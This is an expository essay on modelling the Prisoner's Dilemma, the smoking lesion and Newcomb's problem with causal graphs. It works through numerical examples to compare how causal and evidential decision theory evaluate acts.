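# Modelling the Prisoner's Dilemma with causal graphs, and the limits of causal decision theory's formalisation

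## Games, causal graphs and two ways to suppose an act

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that an agent should choose the act that gives the most reason to expect a good outcome. They agree about most everyday decisions, because an act that is evidence of a good outcome usually helps cause it. They disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes of money.

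Since the 1990s, some decision theorists have stated causal decision theory (CDT) with causal graphs, which statisticians and computer scientists use to work out the effects of interventions. They can then use a graph to calculate what an act would bring about. The calculation needs some game theory and probability, and a little causal modelling.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and dominance

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual story, they are suspects questioned in separate rooms, and cooperating means staying silent while defecting means confessing. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

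| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers are utilities, which measure how much an agent values each outcome, all things considered. If the first player cares what happens to the second, the numbers already include that concern. Someone who objects that a kind person would cooperate is probably thinking of a game with different numbers.

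An act's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the first player thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the second will cooperate, whatever the first does. Then cooperating has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, and defecting has 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. The gap would be 1 at any other probability, because defecting gives the first player 3 instead of 2 if the second cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the second defects. An act dominates another if it does better whatever the state of the world or the other player's act, so defecting dominates cooperating for both players. If both defect, they get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 each they would get if both cooperated.

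Dominance reasoning is sound only if the states of the world it considers do not depend on which act is chosen. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she had fun instead, while failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not. Not studying seems to dominate, because it is better if she is going to pass and better if she is going to fail. But whether she passes depends on what she does. Her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, so studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

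So the states have to be independent of the acts. This independence can be causal, meaning that the act has no influence on the state, or probabilistic, meaning that learning of the act would not change the probability of the state. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the whole difference between CDT and EDT is that CDT requires causal independence and EDT requires probabilistic independence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the separate rooms guarantee only causal independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two players who are psychological twins and know it. Each twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates, but it does not cause the other to cooperate. The dominance argument therefore works against a twin for a causal decision theorist but fails for an evidential one, for much the same reason that it failed in the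 student's case.

### Causal graphs and structural models

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from direct cause to effect, with no loops. The variables with arrows into X are its parents, and those that can be reached from X by following arrows forward are its descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that "direct" is relative to the variables the modeller includes. If the modeller adds a variable that carries the influence of Y on Z, Y may no longer be a direct cause of Z. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than a present one, because it rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one.

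The standard small example is the smoking lesion. It descends from a real episode. In the 1950s, when people learned that smokers get cancer far more often than others, tobacco companies suggested that a gene might produce both the desire to smoke and the disease. The suggestion was false, but it makes a clean thought experiment. Let G stand for having the gene, S for smoking and C for cancer. The graph, which Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, also uses to introduce the dispute, is

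S ← G → C

with no arrow between S and C. The gene is a common cause: a factor that influences two variables and so correlates them although neither affects the other. Suppose that half the population has the gene. People with it smoke with probability 0.8 and people without it with probability 0.2. Cancer has probability 0.5 with the gene and 0.1 without.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over the unmodelled background factors. One such model for the lesion is

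G := 1 if u₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0

S := 1 if u₂ < 0.2 + 0.6G, otherwise 0

C := 1 if u₃ < 0.1 + 0.4G, otherwise 0

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the value 1 means "yes". Each u bundles together everything outside the model that bears on its variable. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes ":=" in place of an equals sign, because these equations run one way only: the right-hand side produces the left. The graph follows from the equations (draw an arrow into each variable from every variable on its right-hand side), but the equations do not follow from the graph, which leaves out how strong each influence is and what form it takes.

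Graphs connect to probabilities through the causal Markov condition. Given the values of its parents, each variable is probabilistically independent of everything except its own descendants. In the lesion graph this means that once someone's gene status is known, finding out whether they smoke gives no further information about cancer. The gene "screens off" smoking from cancer. It follows that the probability of any full combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

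P(g, s, c) = P(g) × P(s | g) × P(c | g)

The condition provably holds when the background factors are independent of each other, but it can fail when they are not. For example, if childhood poverty made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, u₂ and u₃ would be correlated and the three-variable graph would be wrong. Sjölander's remedy is to include every common cause as a variable in the model. A missing common cause is probably the first thing to look for when checking someone else's graph.

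The probabilities alone do not determine which way the arrows point. In *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main formal frameworks for causal questions, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note that A → B → C and A ← B → C imply the same independencies. The lesion numbers would therefore fit a graph S → G → C, in which smoking gives people the gene, just as well as they fit the intended one. The modeller needs separate knowledge about genes to rule that graph out.

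### Observing and intervening

There are two ways to suppose that something is so. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates them with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany had built nuclear weapons by 1944. In indicative supposition, someone adds the hypothesis to what they already believe and adjusts the rest to fit. Since Hitler used no such weapons, they would conclude that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. In subjunctive supposition, they keep history as it was up to the supposed event and ask what would have happened if the programme had succeeded. The likely answer is that Hitler would have used the bomb.

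Ordinary conditional probability, P(Y | X = x), captures the indicative kind: it is the probability of Y once X has been observed to equal x. The causal modeller's version of the subjunctive kind is an intervention, do(X = x), which sets X to x by force. To carry it out in a structural model, delete the equation for X, write X := x in its place and leave every other equation alone. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. The new probabilities come from what is known as the truncated factorisation:

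P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(v | parents of V) over every variable V except X

for combinations of values in which X = x, and zero for all others. If the intervention sets several variables at once, the product leaves out the factor for each of them. Wang and colleagues trace the formula to work by Robins in 1986; Spirtes and co-workers, and then Pearl, arrived at it independently and gave it other names.

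The two kinds of supposition give different numbers in the lesion case. The difference is easiest to see in a group of 1,000 people that matches the stated probabilities exactly.

| | Smokers | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 400, of whom 200 get cancer | 100, of whom 50 get cancer |
| Without the gene | 100, of whom 10 get cancer | 400, of whom 40 get cancer |
| Total | 500, of whom 210 get cancer | 500, of whom 90 get cancer |

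So P(cancer | smoke) = 210/500 = 0.42 and P(cancer | abstain) = 90/500 = 0.18. Smokers get cancer more than twice as often, entirely because 80% of them carry the gene, compared with 20% of abstainers.

Now intervene and make all 1,000 people smoke. The factor P(s | g) drops out of the product and the gene keeps its old frequency, because nothing that anyone does to S can travel backwards along the arrow from G. Of the 500 people with the gene, 250 get cancer; of the 500 without it, 50 do. In symbols,

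P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

Making everyone abstain gives the same sum, so P(cancer | do(abstain)) is also 0.30, which is the overall cancer rate in the population. This match is a useful check on the arithmetic, because the interventional probability must equal the outcome's unconditional probability if no chain of arrows leads from the act to the outcome. The rejected graph S → G → C has such a chain, and under it P(cancer | do(smoke)) would be 0.42. The same table of 1,000 people therefore supports opposite conclusions about whether smoking causes cancer, depending on the direction of the arrow between S and G.

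The method assumes that replacing one equation leaves the others true, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy. This assumption can fail in a medical trial, where giving someone a treatment may change how they behave or report their symptoms, and then the old equation for the outcome no longer holds. For the lesion, the assumption means that the gene causes cancer at the same rate in people who were made to smoke as in people who took it up themselves.

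Interventions also differ from counterfactuals in the strict sense, which concern what would have happened given what in fact did. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone stands to win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, calls heads and loses. Before the flip, the two calls had the same expected value, so the interventional effect of choosing one over the other is zero. Given the loss, however, calling tails would have won $10,000. A person who is still deciding can use only the earlier comparison.

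### The two formulas

Write A for the act, o for an outcome and U for utility. The theories then evaluate an act a as follows:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | A = a) × U(a, o)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(A = a)) × U(a, o)

with both sums running over the possible outcomes. The utilities are the same in the two lines, and so is the instruction to pick the act with the highest total. Only the probability differs. If the agent has already observed something relevant, it goes behind the bar in both formulas, as in the version that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use.

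We can evaluate the lesion case using the utilities from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where smoking adds 1 and cancer subtracts 10.

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 − 10 × 0.42 = −3.2 | 1 − 10 × 0.30 = −2.0 |
| Abstain | −10 × 0.18 = −1.8 | −10 × 0.30 = −3.0 |

EDT in this simple form favours abstaining, and CDT favours smoking. Under CDT, the expected utility of smoking is higher by exactly 1, the value of the pleasure, because the cancer term is the same in both rows. Most people who accept the story's premises find the causal answer more sensible, since abstaining gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer. Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic smoker would already have noticed the craving, so the act would provide no further evidence about the risk of cancer.

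The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models works through a case with the same causal structure but different numbers. Cheryl has a 0.2 chance of a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency raises her chance of eating a banana from 0.1 to 0.9 and, separately, her chance of a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine is worth −20. Under EDT, eating the banana scores about −12 and skipping it about −2.4. Under CDT, the scores are −4.2 and −5.2, which again differ by the value of the treat.

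CDT does not always favour the pleasant act. Sjölander's version of the lesion allows smoking to cause cancer as well. If smoking adds 0.1 to the risk, with or without the gene, the observed rates become 0.52 for smokers and 0.18 for abstainers, and the interventional rates become 0.40 and 0.30. Under CDT, smoking now scores 1 − 4 = −3 and abstaining scores −3, so the agent should be indifferent. Any larger effect would make abstaining the better choice. A survey would find a difference of 0.34 in cancer rates, but CDT counts only the 0.10 that smoking causes. The two formulas agree when no common cause links the act to the outcome.

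Decision theorists mostly take these probabilities to be the agent's own degrees of belief. Sjölander complains, with some justice, that they seldom distinguish these from the true frequencies in a population. The distinction matters because an agent with a mistaken graph can apply the CDT formula correctly and still choose an act that does harm.

CDT predates its formulation in causal graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces it to a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker suggested to David Lewis that an agent should use the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", in place of the probability of S given A. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. Chance events are a problem for this approach, since it may be neither true that a coin would land heads if someone tossed it nor true that it would land tails. Brian Skyrms (1980)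 and Lewis (1981) dropped the conditionals and averaged over hypotheses about the things an agent cannot influence. In Lewis's version these are dependency hypotheses, which fully specify how outcomes depend causally on the agent's acts. Glymour and Meek later proposed treating the act as an intervention in a causal graph, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). All these versions recommend the same acts so long as a case meets the background assumptions of each.

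## Modelling the Prisoner's Dilemma step by step

A modeller applies CDT to the Prisoner's Dilemma by choosing the variables, drawing the arrows, assigning probabilities, cutting the arrows into the act, computing the expected utilities and checking them. The arithmetic is short, and most of the work is in the earlier steps, where the modeller has to choose between alternatives, some of which change the result. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

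### Choosing the variables

The Prisoner's Dilemma can be modelled with four variables. A is the agent's act and O is the opponent's act, and each is either C (cooperate) or D (defect). U is the agent's utility. T is a common cause that makes both players more likely to cooperate or more likely to defect. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, uses almost the same model and suggests that the common cause could be a college course in decision theory or a briefing before the game. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, point out that the criminals in the original story have had a long career of joint crimes before the police separate them.

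Altair leaves U out because the two acts fix the payoff and another node would clutter the calculation. Including U complicates the graph only slightly, and it shows what the agent cares about. Leaving out T matters more. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a graph with only A, O and U, which is enough for CDT because CDT requires only a probability that the opponent will cooperate. But without T, the causal Markov condition makes A and O independent. EDT would then recommend defecting too, and the model could not show why the theories disagree.

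The model does not include the opponent's utility. That utility affects the agent only through the opponent's action, O, so the probabilities for O have to reflect it.

Treating the agent's act as a single node is also a modelling choice. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this is always safe, since an act consists of many events in neurons or transistors. They imagine an agent that might overheat during acts that require more computation, a side effect that a model with one node for the act could miss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one node seems harmless as long as the payoffs depend only on what each player finally does.

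In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) explains that the usual payoffs assume the players want only money for themselves, do not care about each other, will never be in this situation again, and need not fear retaliation or a bad reputation. If one of these assumptions is false, the modeller should change the payoffs or add a variable. For example, if the opponent might take revenge, the graph needs a node for revenge, with an arrow from A and an arrow to U.

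### Drawing the arrows

The graph has four arrows:

A ← T → O

A → U ← O

The graph has no arrow between A and O because the players are in separate rooms and cannot influence each other. It also has no arrow from T to U, so the common cause affects the agent's utility only through the two acts. If a cooperative upbringing also made people feel guilty about defecting, the graph would need an arrow from T to U.

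The graph needs an arrow between A and O only if one player's choice affects the other's, whatever order they move in. Lewis (1979) notes in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the players can choose at the same time or one after the other, so long as neither choice affects the other. But if the opponent sees the agent's move before choosing, the graph needs an arrow from A to O. CDT may then recommend cooperating, because the agent's cooperation could cause the opponent to cooperate.

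Some theorists would object to the arrow from T to A. Spohn and colleagues describe a view, which they think game theorists find attractive, that a choice is an intervention and so has no causes within the model. Two choices could then have no common cause, and a player could not treat one as evidence of the other. They reject this view because choices result from the players' beliefs and desires, and the players had plenty of time before the game to influence each other's. Drawing the arrow is safer for a modeller who wants to compare the theories, because EDT needs it and CDT removes it before calculating.

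Another option is to drop T and join the two acts with an edge that stands for a correlation. This edge reproduces the observed probabilities, which is enough for EDT. It does not work for CDT, because an intervention on A would leave the edge from A to O in place, and the calculation would treat the correlation as an influence. MacDermott and colleagues draw such an edge between the agent's decision and the prediction in one of their graphs of Newcomb's problem. When they need a causal graph, they replace the edge with a common cause, the agent's predisposition.

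### Assigning probabilities

Suppose that T is "cooperative" with probability 0.5 and "uncooperative" with probability 0.5, and that each player independently follows it with probability 0.9. So each player cooperates with probability 0.9 if T is cooperative and 0.1 if it is not. In 1,000 games that match these probabilities exactly, the players choose as follows:

| | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the opponent cooperates | Both defect |
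|---|---|---|---|---|
| T cooperative | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| T uncooperative | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |

CDT uses only the probabilities for T and for O given T. EDT also needs the probability of A given T, so the agent must assign probabilities to their own act while still deciding what to do. Not everyone thinks this is legitimate. In *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) argues that rational choice must not be circular, and derives from this some restrictions on predicting one's own choices that Levi and Spohn had proposed. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that if an agent is certain to defect, the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent cooperates is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero.

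In principle, the numbers could come from data. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent could estimate the probabilities for EDT by watching similar agents make the same decision. For CDT, the agent would need something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns acts to similar agents at random and nobody else in the situation can foresee the assignments.

### Cutting, computing and checking

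EDT leaves the graph alone. The agent cooperates in 500 of the 1,000 games, and the opponent cooperates in 410 of those, so P(O = C | A = C) = 0.82. The agent defects in the other 500 and the opponent cooperates in 90 of those, so P(O = C | A = D) = 0.18. The expected utilities are

Cooperate: 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 0 = 1.64

Defect: 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36

For CDT, delete the arrow from T to A and set A by force. The usual argument for this step, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) puts it, is that an action under my direct control should not change my beliefs about things it does not affect. The factor P(a | t) drops out of the product, which leaves

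P(t, o | do(A = a)) = P(t) × P(o | t)

Adding up over the two values of T gives P(O = C | do(A = a)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whichever act a is. So the expected utilities are

Cooperate: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

Defect: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

EDT therefore recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting. The CDT figures pass the same check as in the lesion case, because the opponent's overall cooperation rate in the table is also 500 out of 1,000.

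We can also check these results by supposing that the agent knows T. The players' acts are then independent, so CDT and EDT should agree. If T is cooperative, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.8. If T is uncooperative, they are worth 0.2 and 1.2. When T is unknown, CDT weights each kind of T by its probability of 0.5, which again gives 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. EDT uses different weights for each act. Since 90% of the agents who cooperate are in games where T is cooperative, its value for cooperating is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64.

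Defectors do better by 1 whether or not T is cooperative, yet cooperators do better by 0.28 over all 1,000 games. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Neal describes the same pattern in a population of embezzlers who belong to groups with different rates of cooperation. If each embezzler plays against someone from their own group, cooperators can earn more on average, because they are more likely to come from a cooperative group. Neal still thinks defecting is rational, since nobody can choose their group. If the embezzlers instead play against people drawn at random from the whole population, cooperators earn less.

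### Why CDT recommends defecting for every p

Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates. The proof first shows that an intervention on A leaves p unchanged and then compares the two acts.

Take any causal graph in which no chain of arrows leads from A to O. Divide the variables into two groups, with A and its descendants in one and everything else, including O, in the other. No variable in O's group has a parent in A's group, because it would then be a descendant of A itself. Now take the truncated factorisation for do(A = a) and sum over A's descendants, starting with those that have no children. Each of their factors sums to 1 and disappears, leaving only the factors for O's group. Summing the ordinary factorisation over A and its descendants leaves exactly the same factors. O therefore has the same probabilities with the intervention as without it:

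P(O = C | do(A = C)) = P(O = C | do(A = D)) = P(O = C) = p

With p fixed, the dominance argument goes through. Cooperating has an expected utility of 2p and defecting one of 2p + 1, as Soares and Fallenstein also find, so the gain from defecting is

p(3 − 2) + (1 − p)(1 − 0) = 1

The result does not depend on these particular payoffs. Altair writes u₄ for defecting against a cooperator, u₃ for mutual cooperation, u₂ for mutual defection and u₁ for cooperating against a defector. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if u₄ > u₃ > u₂ > u₁ for each player. The gain from defecting is then

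p(u₄ − u₃) + (1 − p)(u₂ − u₁)

Both differences are positive, and p and 1 − p cannot both be zero, so the gain is always positive.

The proof holds however strongly the acts are correlated. Lewis accepts this and would defect even if the players were certain to decide alike. Learning something about T before choosing would change p but not which act is better. An opponent of defection therefore has to reject the graph, the payoffs or the rule for evaluating acts. Some theorists have rejected the graph because of cases in which the players are exact copies.

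### When EDT recommends cooperating

Let m be the probability that the opponent's act matches the agent's, and suppose for now that it is the same whichever act the agent chooses. EDT then gives cooperating a value of 2m and defecting a value of 3(1 − m) + m = 3 − 2m. Cooperating has the higher value if

2m > 3 − 2m, that is, if m > 3/4

The worked example has m = 0.82, which is above the threshold. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that cooperating is prudent against an opponent who matches 90% of the time. At that rate, the EDT values are 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

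Players must be quite similar to meet this threshold. If each player follows T with probability f, they match when both follow it or neither does, so m = f² + (1 − f)². This exceeds 3/4 only when f is above about 0.854. At f = 0.8, m is only 0.68, and the expected value under EDT is 1.36 for cooperating and 1.64 for defecting, the reverse of the figures in the example.

For other payoffs, the condition is

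m > (u₄ − u₁) / [(u₄ − u₁) + (u₃ − u₂)]

Lewis uses a game in which a player gets $1,000 for defecting and, separately, $1,000,000 if the other player cooperates. He gives the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, so it is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. The worked example has the same structure, with a payoff of 1 for defecting and 2 if the opponent cooperates, so r is 1/2 and the formula gives 3/4 again. Lewis notes that below the threshold both theories recommend defecting.

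The probability of a match may also depend on the act. In that case, EDT recommends cooperating in the worked game if P(O = C | A = C) exceeds P(O = C | A = D) by more than 1/2. Suppose that T is cooperative with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, and that nothing else changes. The opponent now cooperates with probability 0.89 if the agent cooperates and 0.5 if the agent defects. EDT values cooperating at about 1.78 and defecting at 2, so it recommends defecting. It does so even though the players still match in 82% of games, which would be enough for cooperation if the probability of a match were the same for both acts. The agent was already fairly sure about T, so they learn less about it from their own act. Neal notes more generally that the agent must be uncertain about the common factors, because an agent who knew them would learn nothing about the opponent from their own decision.

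Neal models this uncertainty differently. His agent starts with a prior over the fraction of people who would cooperate, equivalent to having watched 2a people choose, half of whom cooperated. The agent's own act then counts as one more observation. If the agent cooperates, the probability that the opponent will too rises from 1/2 to (a + 1)/(2a + 1), and if the agent defects, it falls by the same amount. With payoffs like those in Lewis's game, EDT recommends cooperating if 2a is less than about 1,000.

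The payoffs in the worked example make it much harder for EDT to recommend cooperating. If a = 1, so that every fraction is equally likely at the start, the opponent cooperates with probability 2/3 if the agent cooperates and 1/3 if the agent defects. The difference is less than 1/2, so EDT recommends defecting, which has an expected payoff of 5/3, compared with 4/3 for cooperating. EDT would recommend cooperating only if the prior carried less weight than one observation. Seeing oneself as a typical member of a population is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating when the stakes are as lopsided as Lewis's, but usually not when they are as close as 2 to 1.

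### Modelling errors and their symptoms

A modeller who notices that the acts are correlated may draw an arrow from A to O without a mechanism in mind. P(O = C | do(A = a)) then changes with the act, and the CDT calculation gives the EDT values, 1.64 for cooperating and 1.36 for defecting. Spohn and colleagues use "magical thinking" for the false idea that a player's action can causally influence what the opponents do. Anyone who draws this arrow should be able to say how the act influences the opponent, for example through a message or because the opponent sees the move.

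A modeller with the right graph will get the same figures by conditioning on A instead of intervening on it. The mistake shows up in the probability of a cooperative T, which should be 0.5 for both acts. If it is 0.9 for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting, the modeller has treated the act as evidence about its own cause.

Intervening on T instead of A is harder to spot, because the modeller has applied do() correctly but to the wrong variable. Setting T to "cooperative" makes both players likely to cooperate and gives the agent an expected utility of 1.90, while setting it to "uncooperative" gives 1.10. The agent is therefore better off if both players have a cooperative background, but can no longer choose that by the time of the game. The mistake is visible in A, which still has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after the intervention when it should have a fixed value. Even someone who could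 control both variables would do best to make T cooperative and then defect, for an expected utility of 2.8.

The graph does not show errors in the payoffs. Suppose the numbers in the payoff table are amounts of money, and the agent values each unit the opponent gets as much as w units of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better by 2w − 1 in both cases, so if w is more than 1/2, it dominates and the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma for this agent. CDT then recommends cooperating, although the graph and the formula are the same.

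A smaller w doesn't change CDT's recommendation but makes it easier for EDT to recommend cooperation, as Neal also observes about his version. At w = 1/4, the matching threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.64. The usual sign of incomplete payoffs is that someone defends cooperation by appealing to loyalty or guilt that the payoffs don't include. The opposite mistake is to include loyalty in the payoffs and then count it again as a separate reason to cooperate.

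### Where p comes from

In the worked example, p is 0.5 because of the probabilities chosen for T, and the rules of the game don't support that choice. The agent has to get p from something else, such as experience with similar opponents or a theory of how this one will reason. If the opponent also optimises, p depends on the opponent's own calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory notes that p is low if the other player follows dominance, and in the limiting case p is 0 and defecting is worth only 1.

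Sjölander remarks that in his model of the smoking lesion, the gene can affect who smokes only if some people follow neither CDT nor EDT, because people who follow either theory choose according to that theory and their beliefs. The same difficulty applies to T. A player who always applies CDT to this game will defect whatever T is, so the 0.9 in the example cannot describe that player. It could describe people who choose partly by temperament, or a population in which T influences which decision theory people adopt.

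CDT recommends defecting for every p, so an agent who only wants to know which act to choose can ignore these problems. But the value of playing is 2p + 1, which ranges from 1 to 3. An agent offered entry to the game for 1.5 should accept if p is 0.5 and refuse if p is 0. In many other games, the best act also depends on p.

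## The same steps applied to Newcomb's problem, the Stag Hunt and other dilemmas

CDT recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma for every p because the agent's act has no influence on the opponent's and defecting dominates. Newcomb's problem has both features. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, neither act dominates, so CDT's recommendation depends on p. If the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma move in turn, the first player's act influences the second's, and CDT can recommend cooperating. In Evidential Blackmail, the agent receives a message before choosing, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to respond.

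### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. The transparent one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to two-box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor that has been right 99% of the time.

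The graph has the same shape as the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

A ← T → F

A → U ← F

In Newcomb's problem, A is the agent's act, F is whether the opaque box is full, and T is the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, which the predictor has studied. No arrow runs from A to F because the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses.

Suppose that agents always act on their predisposition, that the predictor identifies each kind of agent correctly with probability 0.99, and that dollars measure utility. The box is then full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so the EDT values are

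One-box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Two-box: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares print 999,000 for the first of these, apparently by mistake, since they later give 990,000 for the same sum.)

For CDT, delete the arrow from T to A. Let m be the agent's probability that the box is full, which the intervention leaves unchanged. The CDT values are

One-box: m × 1,000,000

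Two-box: m × 1,001,000 + (1 − m) × 1,000 = m × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by 1,000 for every m, and m depends on what the agent believes about T. An agent who thinks the two predispositions are equally likely has m = 0.5 and calculates values of 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an agent who knows that it follows CDT should be almost certain that it will two-box. Then m is about 0.01, and the values are about 10,000 and 11,000. This agent still takes both boxes, though it expects the opaque box to be empty.

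The EDT calculation requires a success rate for each act, so an overall rate of 99% is not enough. Suppose that 99% of people two-box and the predictor always predicts two-boxing. It is right 99% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty and one-boxing is worth nothing. Lewis measures reliability by averaging the success rates for the two acts. This predictor is never right about one-boxers and always right about two-boxers, so its average is 0.5, just below the 0.5005 at which CDT and EDT start to recommend different acts.

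The smoking lesion fits the same model. Following Gibbard and Harper, Yudkowsky and Soares turn Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion by relabelling the predisposition as the lesion, the prediction as cancer, and two-boxing as smoking. CDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason that it recommends smoking. However, many people who would smoke in the lesion case would still take one box. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two-boxing and 31% one-boxing.

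### What the wording leaves open

The physicist William Newcomb, who devised the problem in 1960, said he would take only the opaque box, asking "why fight a God-like being?" Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, reports the remark with Wolpert in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010). They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because the usual wording does not specify which of two games the agent is playing.

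The probability of a choice together with a prediction can be factored in two ways:

P(choice, prediction) = P(prediction | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice, prediction) = P(choice | prediction) × P(prediction)

Both equations are always true, but they correspond to different views of what the predictor and the agent control. One-boxers and two-boxers both maximise expected utility, but in different games. One-boxers think the predictor has fixed P(prediction | choice) at a high accuracy and the agent sets P(choice), in which case the agent should one-box. Two-boxers think the predictor has fixed P(prediction) and the agent sets P(choice | prediction), which must be the same for both predictions because the agent doesn't know which one the predictor made. In that case, the agent should two-box.

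Wolpert and Benford prove that the agent cannot be playing both games. Suppose the agent two-boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction was, and the predictor predicts two-boxing with probability r. The prediction is then right with probability r when the agent two-boxes and 1 − r when the agent one-boxes. These two probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.5. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's exact accuracy is irrelevant.

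A causal graph resolves part of this complaint. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge that the choice causally influences the prediction in the one-boxers' game, and that ordinary game theory would represent this by having the agent move first. In Newcomb's story the predictor moves first, which rules out an arrow from A to F, but the story doesn't explain why the predictor is so accurate. The usual explanation is a common cause, which neither of the two factorings includes.

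Adding T makes the predictor 99% accurate about people who act on their predispositions. Under the interventions that CDT considers, it is right about one-boxing with probability m and about two-boxing with probability 1 − m, which averages exactly 0.5. The conflict that Wolpert and Benford found therefore remains, as a difference between the predictor's accuracy about observed choices and its accuracy about interventions.

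A different explanation of the predictor's accuracy could reverse CDT's recommendation. Suppose a hidden trapdoor removes the million when someone reaches for the transparent box. The graph then needs an arrow from A to F, and CDT recommends one-boxing. A modeller who finds this explanation plausible should state it and draw the arrow.

### Is the Prisoner's Dilemma a Newcomb problem?

Lewis argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, defecting means taking a sure $1,000, and the agent's payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem cell by cell.

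| | Other prisoner cooperates, or predictor expects one-boxing | Other prisoner defects, or predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, or one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect, or two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem, the agent can take or leave $1,000 and may also get $1,000,000, but can do nothing now to affect whether the million comes. The only apparent difference is that the agent gets the million in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the other prisoner leaves their own $1,000, and in Newcomb's problem if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000.

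Lewis removes this difference by taking inessential details out of Newcomb's problem. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. The million only has to depend on some process that could be used to predict the choice, whether or not anyone makes a prediction. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what the replica does. The replica can be a poor one, because the process needs to be only slightly more reliable than chance. The other prisoner is a replica of this sort, being another person in the same situation.

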